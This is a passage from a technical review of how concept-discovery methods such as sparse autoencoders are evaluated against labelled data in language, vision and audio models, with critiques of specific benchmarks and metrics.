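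This connects the two questions better than a plain probe does, because it compares the information in one latent with the information in the others. Härle and colleagues found that ordinary SAEs only partly isolate concepts. They proposed a guided SAE that uses labels during training, and it scored higher in tests on toxicity, writing style and private attributes. But a latent that matches "toxic" because it was trained with that label no longer counts as a discovery.

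### Vector-quantised concepts

Clustering now needs less memory. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, by Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), describes a method that learns a list of about 400 vectors and assigns each token to the nearest one. A small network then rebuilds the token's activation from that vector alone. With 500,000 tokens, the method needed 2.5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 17.5 for k-means. The hierarchical clustering that Dalvi and colleagues used failed beyond 200,000 tokens.

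The tests used AG News, film reviews from the ERASER collection and toxic comments from Jigsaw. Yu and colleagues took the activation behind the model's decision, removed the direction of the concept it belonged to, and measured how much the model's confidence changed. The new method had the largest effect in six of nine comparisons with k-means and hierarchical clustering, though the margins were often tiny. The choice of language model made far more difference than the method used to find the concepts. On AG News, the three methods scored 0.73, 0.72 and 0.72 with RoBERTa, but none scored above 0.03 with Llama 2.

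The gap was wider against an SAE on a Qwen model: 0.44 to 0.34 on AG News, 0.30 to 0.06 on film reviews and 0.30 to 0.09 on toxic comments. But the comparison treated the SAE as a clustering. Yu and colleagues assigned each token only to its strongest latent, although an SAE describes an activation by adding several latents together. They then removed the average activation of the tokens assigned to a latent, rather than the latent's own direction. They present the comparison as complementary rather than as a contest, which seems right.

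The average of any group of activations also includes what all activations have in common, unless that is subtracted first, so removing the average could disturb the model whatever the group represents. Removing the averages of random groups of tokens would be a useful control. The labels serve here only as tasks for the model to perform, so none of these scores shows that a concept corresponds to "sports" or "toxic".

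### Concepts with many values

Labels such as "animal" or "country" cover many different things, and it's unclear whether one direction can represent them. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MAXBENCH* with animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. They compared ten methods for finding a concept in four language models. Some of the methods return one direction, and others return a set of directions, a flat region (affine subspace) or a curve.

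To test whether a region represents animals, the researchers pick random points in it and mix each one into the model's activations while the model answers an unrelated question. A language model then judges whether the answer mentions an animal, is fluent and still addresses the question. The benchmark also measures how varied the animals are across the answers, so a region whose answers mention only dogs scores badly. The final score is the harmonic mean of these four results, each scored from 0 to 2.

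On Gemma 3 1B, a set of SAE latents scored 0.99, compared with 1.54 to 1.59 for the flat regions. Part of this gap comes from the set-up. The flat regions were centred on the average activation for the concept, while the SAE's directions started from zero, and Appapogu and colleagues found that the choice of centre accounts for much of the advantage. On this model, picking points at random around the concept's average scored 1.39 without any learned directions at all. (It did much worse on the other three models.)

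The sampling also seems unfair to SAEs. The benchmark draws the amount of each direction from a normal distribution around zero, so half of them are negative. An SAE latent can never be negative, and subtracting a "mammal" latent may well push the model away from animals. A fairer test would draw amounts that the latents can take. Until someone runs that test, the low score is weak evidence that SAEs fail to find concepts with many values, though it does show that using a few latents is a poor way to produce them.

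### Checking against concepts that people wrote down

All the labels so far divide texts into classes. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) used something closer to ground truth, a few concepts that people had written down for each document. It took 200 documents each from BILLS, which contains summaries of US legislation, and WIKI, which contains short passages from Wikipedia. The researchers averaged Gemma 2 9B's activations over each document and used each method to generate five concepts from the average alone, without the text.

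A language model then scored the answers. Coverage is how much of the human list the five concepts capture, and importance is how much each concept matters to the document. Redundancy is the share of concepts that nearly repeat an earlier one, such as "Fishing" after "Fisheries". Repeats get no credit for importance. The model also scored coverage and importance against the document itself, in case the human list had left something out.

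Balasubramanian and Feizi compared a large SAE with an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and with their own method, HARP. HARP, which involves no training, gives a language model a searchable store of 26 million activations together with the text around each. The language model looks up activations similar to a given activation, guesses what they have in common, removes that direction from the activation and searches again with what is left. HARP had the best coverage and importance on both collections, BILLS and WIKI, and its coverage was 1.6 to 1.9 times that of the trained methods. The oracle had the highest redundancy, 0.24 on BILLS and 0.31 on WIKI, compared with less than about 0.10 for the SAE and HARP.

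The SAE's weak result reflects its descriptions as well as its latents. Balasubramanian and Feizi say the descriptions were often vague, and a judge who sees only "legal terms" can't give credit for a latent that responds to fishing quotas. The averaging may also have hurt the SAE, since SAEs normally train on single-token activations, which look quite different from an average over a whole document.

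HARP also had a different advantage on BILLS. It did badly at first because its store contained few legal texts. The researchers added some from outside the test documents, and its performance recovered. They rightly count this flexibility in HARP's favour, since an SAE would need retraining. But they adapted HARP to the test after seeing it do badly and left the SAE unchanged, so the WIKI result is the fairer comparison.

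## Tests on vision: image classes, objects and attributes

Image labels can record where something is as well as whether it is there, so researchers can compare a concept with the exact region it should cover. This practice goes back to *Network Dissection*, which compared the neurons of image classifiers with a collection of labels called Broden. Broden merged five existing datasets and covered 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels applied to individual pixels, and one pixel could have several, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counted as "black", "leg" and "cat".

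The study enlarged each neuron's grid of activations to the size of the image, marked where the neuron was most active, and measured how much the marked areas overlapped with each label across the whole dataset. It then summarised each layer by its number of "unique detectors", which counts the different labels that at least one neuron matched, so ten neurons that all detect dogs count once.

Neurons in early layers mostly matched colours and textures, while later layers had more object and part detectors. To check the matches, people looked at 15 images with a neuron's active regions highlighted and said whether the label described most of those regions. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, they accepted 71% of the labels, compared with 91% of the descriptions that other people had written for the same neurons. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the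 human descriptions but only 37% of the labels, because Broden lacked good names for much of what those neurons respond to.

The study also tested whether arbitrary directions in activation space match labels as well as individual neurons do. It applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it, but the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. The longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concludes that neurons are more interpretable than one would expect of an arbitrary set of axes. This is compatible with the later view that many neurons are polysemantic. The test compares neurons only with *random* directions, and carefully chosen directions could still beat both.

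### Classes, masks and attributes

Vision researchers use three main kinds of proxy label. An image class, such as "fire engine", applies to a whole picture, and each picture usually has only one. An object mask marks the pixels that belong to an object or one of its parts. An attribute is a property such as "striped breast". Each picture has many attributes, and annotators usually record them for the whole picture.

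Class labels are the easiest to obtain. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tests dictionaries on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and on scenes, foods, textures and facial emotions. For each category, it uses 50 training images to pick the one or five latents that best separate that category from everything else.

However, a class label is a poor test of whether a latent detects a concept like "wheel" or "fur". Suppose ImageNet's classes are equally common, and wheels appear in every picture from 40 of them and nowhere else. A latent that detects wheels perfectly has a recall of 1 for "fire engine" but a precision of 1/40, which gives an F1 of about 0.05. It does equally badly on the other 39 classes. Fur appears in even more classes, so a perfect fur latent would do worse. Allowing five latents helps, because "wheel", "red" and "ladder" together might pick out fire engines. But a good score then shows that the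 dictionary contains latents that are useful together, without showing what any one of them represents.

Scores based on class labels can also be too high. A latent that fires on open sea would match "container ship" quite well, and the label could not show that the latent responds to the water rather than the ship.

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with their captions, and found latents for "striped", "turquoise" and "asleep". The "asleep" latent responded to sleeping animals of different species, so a test based on species would have missed it. Rao and colleagues point out that few datasets have labels for concepts, and that those labels may not match the concepts a method discovers. They asked people to rate the concepts instead.

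### Rediscovering the categories of ADE20K

Object masks avoid some of these problems, because a wheel latent can fire correctly on the wheels without covering the rest of the vehicle. Beattie and colleagues used ADE20K's masks for their rediscovery test on DINOv3, a model that learned from images without labels or captions. They divided each image into 256 patches and trained SAEs on 100 million patch activations from ImageNet. They used ADE20K's labels only afterwards, to find the best one-latent probe for each of the 151 classes.

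They did the same with k-means, PCA and semi-NMF, a variant of NMF that allows negative numbers in its dictionary. The error below is the share of the variation in ImageNet activations that each method does not reconstruct. Coverage is again the share of classes matched with an average precision of at least 0.3.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Active concepts per patch | Mean average precision | Coverage |
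|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.51 | 1 | 0.03 | 3% |
| PCA | 0.29 | 256 | 0.09 | 8% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.30 | 256 | 0.09 | 8% |
| Basic SAE | 0.17 | 379 | 0.22 | 26% |
| Matryoshka SAE with TopK | 0.21 | 64 | 0.39 | 58% |

The basic SAE has a lower error than the older methods but uses more concepts per patch. When Beattie and colleagues varied the settings, k-means and PCA offered competitive trade-offs between error and sparsity. The methods differed much more in which classes they recovered. The best k-means cluster for "person" fired on roads. PCA had a component for people, though it often covered only part of the body, and it had no recognisable component for "toilet". Semi-NMF and the SAE found concepts for both "person" and "toilet".

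Other comparisons also show that reconstruction error is a poor guide to how many classes an SAE recovers. A Matryoshka SAE without TopK had an error of 0.59, higher than that of k-means, but covered 41% of the classes. When the researchers replaced DINOv3 with Perception Encoder, a model trained on images and text, the error fell to 0.12, but coverage also fell, to 9%. Larger versions of DINOv3 were harder to reconstruct, yet SAEs recovered more classes from them.

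The comparison with the older methods is uneven, however. PCA had only 256 directions from which to choose the best match for each class, while the SAE had 16,384. K-means also had 16,384 clusters, but that is more than 100 per class, and each patch can belong to only one cluster. If a class were spread evenly over 100 perfectly pure clusters, the best one would cover just 1% of it. That would explain why k-means had high purity and almost no coverage. A run with a few hundred clusters would have been a fairer comparison. The gap between the SAE designs is easier to trust because they all had the same number of latents.

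Even a good latent may cover its object incompletely. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) describes latents that leave holes in the middle of an object, with different latents explaining neighbouring patches of the same region. The paper attributes this partly to the SAE's loss, which treats every patch separately and so would be the same if the patches of an image were shuffled. Activations do depend on position, however. In DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, a patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image.

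Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits each patch's code into a smooth part that should resemble its neighbours' codes and a remainder for local detail. It recovered known concepts better than standard SAEs in 288 of 300 tests on artificial data. On DINOv2, its latents filled out regions more completely, but reconstruction was somewhat worse, mostly in fine spatial detail. The artificial data are the more persuasive evidence, because a method designed around concepts that form regions should match hand-drawn masks better almost by construction. Some holes in the regions could also accurately reflect the network, since it might well represent a window differently from the wall around it.

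### Scoring where a concept appears

Masks can also be used to score location specifically. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) used three such scores to evaluate their "concept foundation model", a Matryoshka SAE with 8,192 latents trained on patch activations from CLIP. Before training the SAE, they smoothed the activations so that patches with similar content had similar vectors. The labels came from COCO-Stuff and PartImageNet, which marks parts of objects.

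Locality measures how well some concept covers each labelled region:

$$\text{Locality} = \underset{\text{labels } l}{\text{mean}}\ \ \underset{\text{images } x}{\text{mean}}\ \ \max_{c}\ o(c, l, x).$$

Here $o(c, l, x)$ is the overlap (IoU) between concept $c$ and label $l$ in image $x$, and the average over images covers only those that contain the label. Consistency moves the maximum outside the average over images:

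$$\text{Consistency} = \underset{\text{labels } l}{\text{mean}}\ \ \max_{c}\ \ \underset{\text{images } x}{\text{mean}}\ o(c, l, x).$$

This time the average includes every image where the concept or the label is present, and an image with only one of them counts as zero.

Requiring the same concept across images can lower the score considerably. Suppose two images contain a wheel. One concept overlaps the wheel by 0.6 in the first image and is absent from the second, and another concept does the reverse. Locality uses the better concept for each image and averages 0.6, while consistency uses one concept for both and averages 0.3. For CFM, locality was 44.3 out of 100 on PartImageNet and 44.5 on COCO-Stuff, while consistency was 15.3 and 13.1.

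The third score, impurity, measures how a concept's activation in an image is divided among the labels. If $p_l$ is the share that falls on label $l$, with background counted as a label, the impurity is the entropy $-\sum_l p_l \log p_l$, averaged over images and concepts. It is 0 when all the activation falls on one label and about 0.69 when it is split equally between two. CFM scored 0.333 on PartImageNet and 0.539 on COCO-Stuff.

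Wittenmayer and colleagues also report what happened when they changed one part of the design at a time. These are the results on PartImageNet, for SAEs trained on ImageNet:

| Version | Locality (higher is better) | Consistency (higher is better) | Impurity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, 12 active concepts per patch | 43.4 | 15.4 | 0.338 |
| 6 active concepts | 39.9 | 16.0 | 0.355 |
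| 128 active concepts | 50.2 | 13.1 | 0.332 |
| No smoothing | 43.2 | 11.8 | 0.219 |
| Basic SAE with the $\lambda$ penalty | 48.0 | 2.8 | 0.688 |

The basic SAE has better locality than the default but almost no consistency. In nearly every image, some latent happens to cover the right region, but it is a different latent each time. Locality also rises with the number of active concepts, which suggests that it partly reflects how many candidates there are. I would not call a dictionary well grounded based on locality alone.

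Impurity is calculated within one image at a time, so a concept that fires on wheels in some images and on dogs in others can still score a perfect 0, as can a concept that fires only on background. Impurity can also improve considerably while consistency gets worse, as happened when the smoothing was removed.

Consistency is the strictest of the three, but it penalises feature splitting. If half the labelled heads belong to dogs and the dictionary has a separate concept for dog heads, that concept scores zero on every other head. This may be why CFM's concepts did better with human annotators than against the labels. In a study of about 900 concepts, annotators saw the five images that activated each concept most strongly, and rated more than half of the concepts as mostly or completely consistent.

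*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) reuses these scores and adds a retrieval test. The test takes an image region showing part of an object, finds the regions in other images with the most similar concept descriptions, and checks whether they show the same part, including in other categories of object. The paper's own method assigns each patch to exactly one of 1,024 concepts and stores variations in appearance separately, so that different-looking noses can share a concept. It beat other methods that learn without labels on most of the retrieval measures, by up to 5.9 percentage points for the top result on birds.

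### Bird attributes and everyday objects

Klotz and colleagues worked with whole images instead of patches, taking one activation per image from CLIP and one from DINOv2. They trained four types of SAE on these activations: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. They trained each type in six sizes, from 128 to 4,096 latents. All but the JumpReLU SAEs used a limit of 32 active latents.

The labels came from two datasets. CUB contains photographs of birds, labelled with 312 attributes such as the shape of the bill or the colour of the underparts. COCO contains photographs of everyday scenes, and the researchers used its 80 object categories as concepts. They used their matching-pursuit algorithm to match each label to up to three latents, and subtracted the score of an untrained SAE.

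They also trained a supervised probe for each label on the full activation to measure how much label information it contained. On CUB, every SAE scored well below these probes, so the activations contain information about many attributes that no small group of latents isolates.

Three latents matched better than one for every type of SAE. Matches were also better on COCO than on CUB, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to COCO having fewer, broader labels that are easier to tell apart. On CUB with CLIP, the best dictionary size varied by SAE type. BatchTopK did best with 512 latents and Matryoshka with 256, while TopK improved up to 2,048 latents and JumpReLU up to 4,096, apart from an early dip. On COCO, larger dictionaries generally matched at least as well as smaller ones.

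### When a match rests on company

A latent may match an object label well on photographs because it responds to things that often appear with the object. The "sports ball" latent, for example, responded to tennis in general. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs contain a ball, and a latent fires on 90 tennis scenes, 80 of which contain a ball. Its F1 for "ball" is 0.84. A latent that detects balls but misses 20 and raises 10 false alarms has the same F1. Testing on more photographs of the same kind would not distinguish the two latents.

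Klotz and colleagues used the image-editing model Flux2 to build two collections of image pairs on the principle of removing one element and leaving the rest, as in removing a ball but leaving the court.

For synCUB, the researchers gave the model a photograph of a bird and a second photograph showing the attribute they wanted, and asked it to change only that attribute. A plain breast might become spotted while the pose and background stay the same. For synCOCO, the model removed every instance of one kind of object, such as umbrellas. They only removed objects because inserting them would often produce absurd scenes, such as a car where a table had been. They chose the category with the fewest instances in the picture or, in a tie, the one with the largest area.

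### Deriving TAPAScore

The pairs lead to a score that Klotz and colleagues call the Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore. It starts from the latents already matched to a label on the original photographs. Let $I$ be that set, and let $z_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is active on the original image and 0 if not, with $\hat z_i$ the same for the edited image. The set counts as active if any of its latents is, so its response to the edit is

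$$\delta = \max_{i \in I} \hat z_i - \max_{i \in I} z_i.$$

This is 1 if the set switches on, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if nothing changes. Changing a breast from plain to spotted removes one attribute and adds another, so each synCUB pair yields two responses. Averaging them separately over all pairs gives $\Delta_{\text{add}}$, which should be positive, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$, which should be negative. The score is the difference,

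$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

In the tennis example, suppose the editing model removes the ball from all 100 photographs that have one. The tennis latent was active on 80 of them and is still active on 78, because the rackets and nets remain. Its $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.02 and its score is 0.02. The number of photographs on which the ball latent is active falls from 80 to 5, which gives a score of 0.75.

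The maximum score is 2 on synCUB but 1 on synCOCO, where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is set to zero, so scores on the two collections are not on the same scale. A low score is also ambiguous, because a set of latents that was inactive on the original image can't switch off. A latent that detects balls but misses most of them therefore scores low too. The score depends only on whether a latent is active, so a latent that falls from very strong to barely active counts as unchanged.

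### Better matches, worse responses

On CUB with CLIP, the matching score and TAPAScore, which measures the response to edits, rose and fell roughly together as the dictionary grew for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. For TopK SAEs, the matching score kept improving up to 2,048 latents, but TAPAScore peaked at a small dictionary size and then dropped steeply. Anyone choosing a TopK SAE by its match with the labels would therefore have picked one whose latents responded poorly when the attribute itself changed. JumpReLU SAEs showed no such drop.

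On COCO, the matching score and TAPAScore both rose until the dictionary had between 512 and 1,024 latents. With larger dictionaries, the matching score levelled off or rose slightly, while TAPAScore fell for BatchTopK and TopK, and for JumpReLU at the largest size. Matryoshka SAEs kept improving up to 2,048 latents, though their responses were weaker overall.

Klotz and colleagues then treated every combination of SAE type and size as one data point and correlated the two scores. The correlation was positive on the bird images, and strongest for the version of matching they recommend. On COCO, it was close to zero with up to three latents per label and negative with only one.

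Part of this disagreement may come from differences in which labels the scores cover and how they weight them. The matching score gives all 312 bird attributes equal weight, but synCUB edits only 43 of them. On COCO the two scores cover almost the same categories, but TAPAScore averages over image pairs, so categories with many pairs, especially "person", count for more. Computing both scores on the same labels with the same weights would show how much of the disagreement remains. Differences in labels and weights seem unlikely to explain the TopK result, since the other types of SAE had the same labels and weights and did not show that collapse.

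On DINOv2, TopK's responses still declined on the bird images, but less steeply, and Matryoshka SAEs responded best at the largest dictionary sizes. Klotz and colleagues' recommendation to use moderate dictionary sizes is therefore based mostly on the CLIP results. Their DINOv2 network was much smaller than their CLIP network, so the difference in results may have more to do with network size than with how the two models learned.

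### Faulty edits and missing labels

Image-editing models make mistakes, so synCOCO needed heavy pruning. Klotz and colleagues generated 9,000 pairs and used a classifier to flag those where the edit seemed to have failed. They then manually checked all 2,504 pairs that had passed and rejected 36% of them, mostly because part of the object was still there. They also manually checked and restored 933 of the flagged pairs, which brought the final total to 2,534. The category "mouse" was dropped because none of its edits worked.

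People checked the bird pairs less thoroughly, reviewing only the 54% that the classifier had flagged. They removed 130 of the 3,063 pairs. In a later blind check, they rejected 11% of a sample of unflagged pairs, and Klotz and colleagues therefore estimated the remaining error rate at roughly 10%. The rate could be a little higher, because some bad pairs probably survived the original review. People had removed only about 8% of flagged pairs in that review, but they rejected 21% of flagged pairs in the blind check.

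An edit that fails pulls every SAE's score towards zero, which has little effect on their ranking. An edit that changes something extra is a bigger problem because it can give credit to the wrong latent. Klotz and colleagues therefore measured how often the latents for *untouched* labels switched on or off. The rate was 12% on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They call this low, but 21% of 312 attributes means that a single edit to a bird changes the response for around 65 attributes that should have stayed the same. Some of those changes may be legitimate, since attributes can share latents. For example, "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" might both use a latent for "yellow".

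Any faults in the original labels also affect TAPAScore, because the labels determine which latents it tests. For "purple underparts", which very few birds in CUB have, none of the four images that most strongly activated the matched latents showed the attribute. Editing a bird's underparts to purple would then test latents that have nothing to do with purple. For "striped breast", the latents seemed to be right and some of the labels wrong. TAPAScore also doesn't test latents that match no label. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of these represent backgrounds or low-level patterns that matter to the model, but neither of their scores can check this.

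## Tests on audio: sound events, speech and music

Sounds add together, so a single moment of a recording can contain a dog's bark, traffic and a radio. In a photograph, near objects hide what is behind them, so an annotator can assign most pixels to one thing. Most audio labels apply to a whole clip, and annotators seldom record when a sound occurs. Many audible properties also have no event name, such as pitch, loudness, the speaker's identity and timbre (the quality that distinguishes a flute from a violin playing the same note).

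Audio labels are "weak" if they apply to a whole clip and "strong" if they give start and end times. HuBERT, a speech model, computes 50 activations per second, so a ten-second clip has 500 frames and a half-second bark fills 25 of them. If every frame is given the clip's weak label, "dog", a latent that fires exactly on the bark has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.05, so its F1 is about 0.10. Using the latent's maximum over the clip avoids this penalty, but a latent that fires at random on 1% of frames would then count as active in 99% of clips.

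In *The Benefit Of Temporally-Strong Labels In Audio Event Classification*, Hershey, Ellis and colleagues (2021) measured how much a classifier gains from strong labels, which add the timing that weak labels leave out. They collected strong labels, accurate to about 0.1 seconds, for 67,000 of 1.8 million training clips. Fine-tuning on a mix of weak and strong labels raised the classifier's $d'$ on a strongly labelled test set from 1.13 to 1.39. This metric is the distance, in standard deviations, between the classifier's outputs for present and absent sounds. The increase corresponds to AUROC rising from about 0.79 to 0.84.

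### AudioSet and ESC-50

Those clips came from Google Research's *AudioSet*, which has 2,084,320 ten-second clips from YouTube videos. Google's researchers assembled by hand a hierarchy of 632 sound classes, such as "Child speech", "Ukulele" and "Boing", and searched YouTube for videos likely to contain each sound. The dataset uses 527 of the classes.

The hierarchy lets researchers test a latent at several levels of detail. For example, a latent that misses most speech may still match "Child speech" well. The clips also contain sounds that naturally occur together, which is realistic but makes it hard to tell which sound a latent responds to, as with objects in photographs.

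ESC-50 is much smaller and tidier. Piczak's *ESC-50* contains 2,000 five-second clips in 50 classes of 40 clips each, in five groups: animals, natural soundscapes and water, human sounds other than speech, indoor sounds, and urban noise. Soundata's *ESC-50 Dataset Loader* reports that the clips come from public field recordings and that the five test folds keep clips from the same recording together. The dataset can test whether a latent separates one kind of sound from 49 others, but not whether it can pick that sound out of a mixture. Each fold has only eight clips per class, so one clip changes recall by 12.5 percentage points.

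### From playlists to neurons

Early work on music started from examples that people had already grouped. Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue (2022), in *Learning Unsupervised Hierarchies of Audio Concepts*, trained a classifier for each of 3,635 playlists from the streaming service Deezer, using the playlist's tracks as examples, and took a concept activation vector from each classifier. The classifiers were right 84% of the time on average, but they couldn't distinguish Japanese jazz from British jazz. The only unsupervised step was the last, in which an algorithm arranged the concepts in a tree, with those similar to many others near the top.

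*AND* (2024) applied the approach of *Network Dissection* to sound by generating written descriptions of single neurons in acoustic models. Work applying sparse autoencoders to audio models followed in 2025.

### Events and phonemes in speech models

*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of HuBERT, which was trained on unlabelled speech, and Whisper, which was trained to transcribe speech. Each SAE had 6,144 latents, with an average of 50 active per frame, and was trained on about 2,800 hours of speech, music and environmental sound.

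To find latents for particular sound events, Aparin and colleagues assembled 1,000 samples from five labelled collections, including ESC-50. They tried many thresholds for each latent and counted a match if F1 exceeded 0.5 at any of them. One HuBERT latent matched whispering with an F1 of 0.6. Both models had latents for laughter, sighing and sneezing, but neither had a reliable match for breathing or "animal sounds". They suggest that the models encode these in a distributed way.

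Feature splitting would produce the same result for animals, since a latent that perfectly detects one of ten equally common animals has an F1 of only 0.18 for animals as a whole. The SAEs did contain a latent with the automatic description "birds chirping".

Rare labels can also easily match by chance, because the matching rule picks the latent and the threshold on the same samples. If only five of the 1,000 samples carry a label, a latent whose two strongest samples both carry it gets an F1 of 0.57 with a threshold just below them. A random latent has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of this, but the 24 SAEs have about 147,000 latents between them, so around three would pass. The whispering result is less likely to be due to chance, since HuBERT had matching latents on five consecutive layers.

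Aparin and colleagues gave a latent a phoneme label if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the frames on which the latent was active. They counted a frame as correct if at least one active latent had the right label. Accuracy was 0.92 for Whisper and 0.89 for HuBERT. This rule is very lenient. If 50 active latents had labels chosen at random from 40 phonemes, 72% of frames would still count as correct. The 0.92 is hard to interpret without the true chance level, which is probably lower than 72% because many latents have no phoneme label.

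Aparin and colleagues used recordings of spoken letters to test whether each vowel has latents of its own. One or two latents were enough to recognise a vowel, but so were one or two of HuBERT's own neurons. Removing a vowel took many more, as a classifier could still recognise "A" until the researchers had removed 1,152 latents, or 19% of the dictionary. Recognition of the other vowels began to worsen at about 27%. When they added a standard penalty on the classifier's weights, removing 160 to 400 latents was enough. They prefer the version without the penalty, because the penalty could hide information that is still there, but they acknowledge that this version is unstable because there were more latents than training recordings.

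They also report that over half of the latents recur when training starts from a different random seed. A latent counted as recurring if its active frames overlapped with those of some latent in the other run with an IoU above 0.5. On HuBERT, over half recurred at only two of the five layers they list. On recorded speech, 4,295 of the 6,144 latents recurred at layer 10, but only 1,768 at layer 4 and 419 at layer 1. The whispering latent came from layer 4, so another run might not have found it.

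Their most practical result is a reduction in how often Whisper detects speech in noise. Shifting 100 latents cut these false detections from 37% to 11% of recordings, while the word error rate rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. Part of the drop in false detections may come from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. On one noise collection, passing activations through the SAE without shifting any latents had already lowered the false detection rate from 51% to 36%.

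### Names written by other models

Researchers still have to name latents that match no label, and doing so by listening is slow. Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, estimated that playing ten examples for each of 655 latents would take 18 hours. Researchers therefore often use another model to name them.

Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, did this for Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. Their method has three steps:

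1. For each latent, multiply its average activation in a clip by the share of the clip's tokens on which it fires. Keep the four clips with the highest result.
2. Use CLAP, a model that learned to match recordings with text, to measure how alike those four clips are compared with the four lowest. Keep the 5,000 latents with the clearest difference.
3. Have a second audio language model caption the four clips, and a text model describe what the captions have in common.

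Step 1 penalizes latents that respond to brief sounds. A latent that fires at strength 10 for 1% of a clip has the same average activation as one that fires at strength 0.1 throughout, but scores 100 times lower.

Faisal and colleagues compared the resulting names with the labels of FSD50K, a collection of sound recordings, and accepted a pair if CLAP rated their similarity above 0.7. F1 was 0.60, compared with 0.08 for names given to Qwen2-Audio's own neurons and 0.15 for names based on random clips. Here F1 measures agreement between words, so it depends on CLAP's judgement as well as on the latents. (The paper also credits deeper layers with better concepts, but the three monosemanticity scores it gives for different layers reappear elsewhere as scores for different dictionary sizes at a single layer.)

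Expert listeners checked the names without relying on another model. They rated the names of 50 random concepts 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.13 for the neurons' names. However, they heard the most representative clips, the same clips used to produce the names. The ratings show that the names describe those clips accurately, but they do not test whether a latent fires whenever its sound occurs.

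Raising latents linked to happiness also changed 75% of Qwen2-Audio's "neutral" answers to "happy", while raising neurons instead changed 13%. The change from "happy" to "angry" worked 47% of the time. Faisal and colleagues did not compare these latents with random ones, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the model.

Singh and colleagues included a random comparison in their study of the music generator MusicGen. They trained SAEs on several layers of a small and a large version and kept latents that fired on between 1% and 25% of tracks. This left 4,697 latents, half of them from one SAE on an early layer of the large model. The upper limit excludes many broad concepts, because a latent counts as firing on a track if it fires for even one 20-millisecond step. For example, it would exclude a latent for drums if more than a quarter of the tracks had a drumbeat.

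Google's Gemini generated names from the ten clips that activated each latent most strongly, and existing music classifiers supplied tags as an alternative. Eighty listeners, half for each method, chose the best label for each latent. Those who chose among tags were more confident (3.96 out of 5) than those who chose among Gemini's names (3.19). But the classifiers can only supply tags from a fixed list, and Singh and colleagues had to name by hand the latents they present as having no counterpart in music theory, such as "electronic beeps and boops".

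They then added each latent's direction to MusicGen's activations as it generated a "simple melody". This moved the music closer to the latent's own examples, as measured by CLAP, for 15% to 35% of latents, depending on the SAE. Random changes should have moved it closer for about half, so most latents did not steer the music as intended. For the 50 latents that worked best, ten listeners picked the clip that matched the target. They chose the steered clip in 66 of 100 trials, the unsteered one in 17, and one steered in a random direction in 17. This is good evidence that some latents control the sounds they respond to, which is all that Singh and colleagues set out to show.

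### Describing sounds with a fixed vocabulary

One way to avoid naming latents is to start with the names. Zhang, Thomaz and Lu (2025), in *Transformation of audio embeddings into interpretable, concept-based representations*, took the 2,000 most common English tags that people had given to FSD50K's recordings. CLAP converts each tag into a vector in the same space as its vectors for sounds. If $C$ has these tag vectors as its columns, a recording's vector $z$ can be approximated by a non-negative mixture of them:

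$$\min_{w \ge 0}\ \lVert Cw - z\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

This is the factorisation used in concept discovery, except that the dictionary is fixed in advance and only the amounts $w$ come from the recording. If CLAP represents a sound that nobody tagged, the method can only describe it as a mixture of listed words. The method can still reveal something about a dataset. For example, the top words for recordings labelled "beach" included "splashing" and "children", which suggests that the beaches were busy.

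Classification using the mixtures was 93.7% accurate on ESC-50, compared with 93.9% using the original vectors. On AudioSet, mean average precision was 0.265 compared with 0.268. The mixtures therefore lose little information, but these results don't show that the words are right, because the classification uses the rebuilt vector $Cw$. Each mixture contained 90 to 100 words, which is a lot for a five-second clip of one sound. A stronger penalty reduced this to between 35 and 45.

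### Pitch, loudness and timbre

For properties without event names, researchers can calculate labels from the sound itself. Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied three of the compressed representations that audio generators work with. They trained SAEs on each, then trained a linear probe on all the latents to predict pitch, loudness and timbre. A pitch-tracking program supplied the pitch labels, and loudness came from the signal's energy. As a stand-in for timbre they used the spectral centroid,

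$$\frac{\sum_f f\,A(f)}{\sum_f A(f)},$$

where $A(f)$ is the strength of the sound at frequency $f$. It measures how bright a sound is, so two quite different instruments can have the same value.

The probes predicted the right pitch out of 66 options 75% to 87% of the time. Timbre was the hardest, with 17% to 46% accuracy over 20 options. Guessing would be right 5% of the time if those 20 options were equally common. Loudness reached 56% to 63% on EnCodec, a widely used audio compressor, but only 17% to 49% on the other two representations.

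The pitch labels are questionable because the program returns one pitch at a time, but 11 of the 31 hours of audio were four-part chorales and nearly 8 were drums. Paek and colleagues give no results for a probe on the original representation, so it is unclear what the SAE contributed. Because the probes use the whole dictionary, their accuracy does not show that any single latent represents a pitch.

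### Accent in audio codecs

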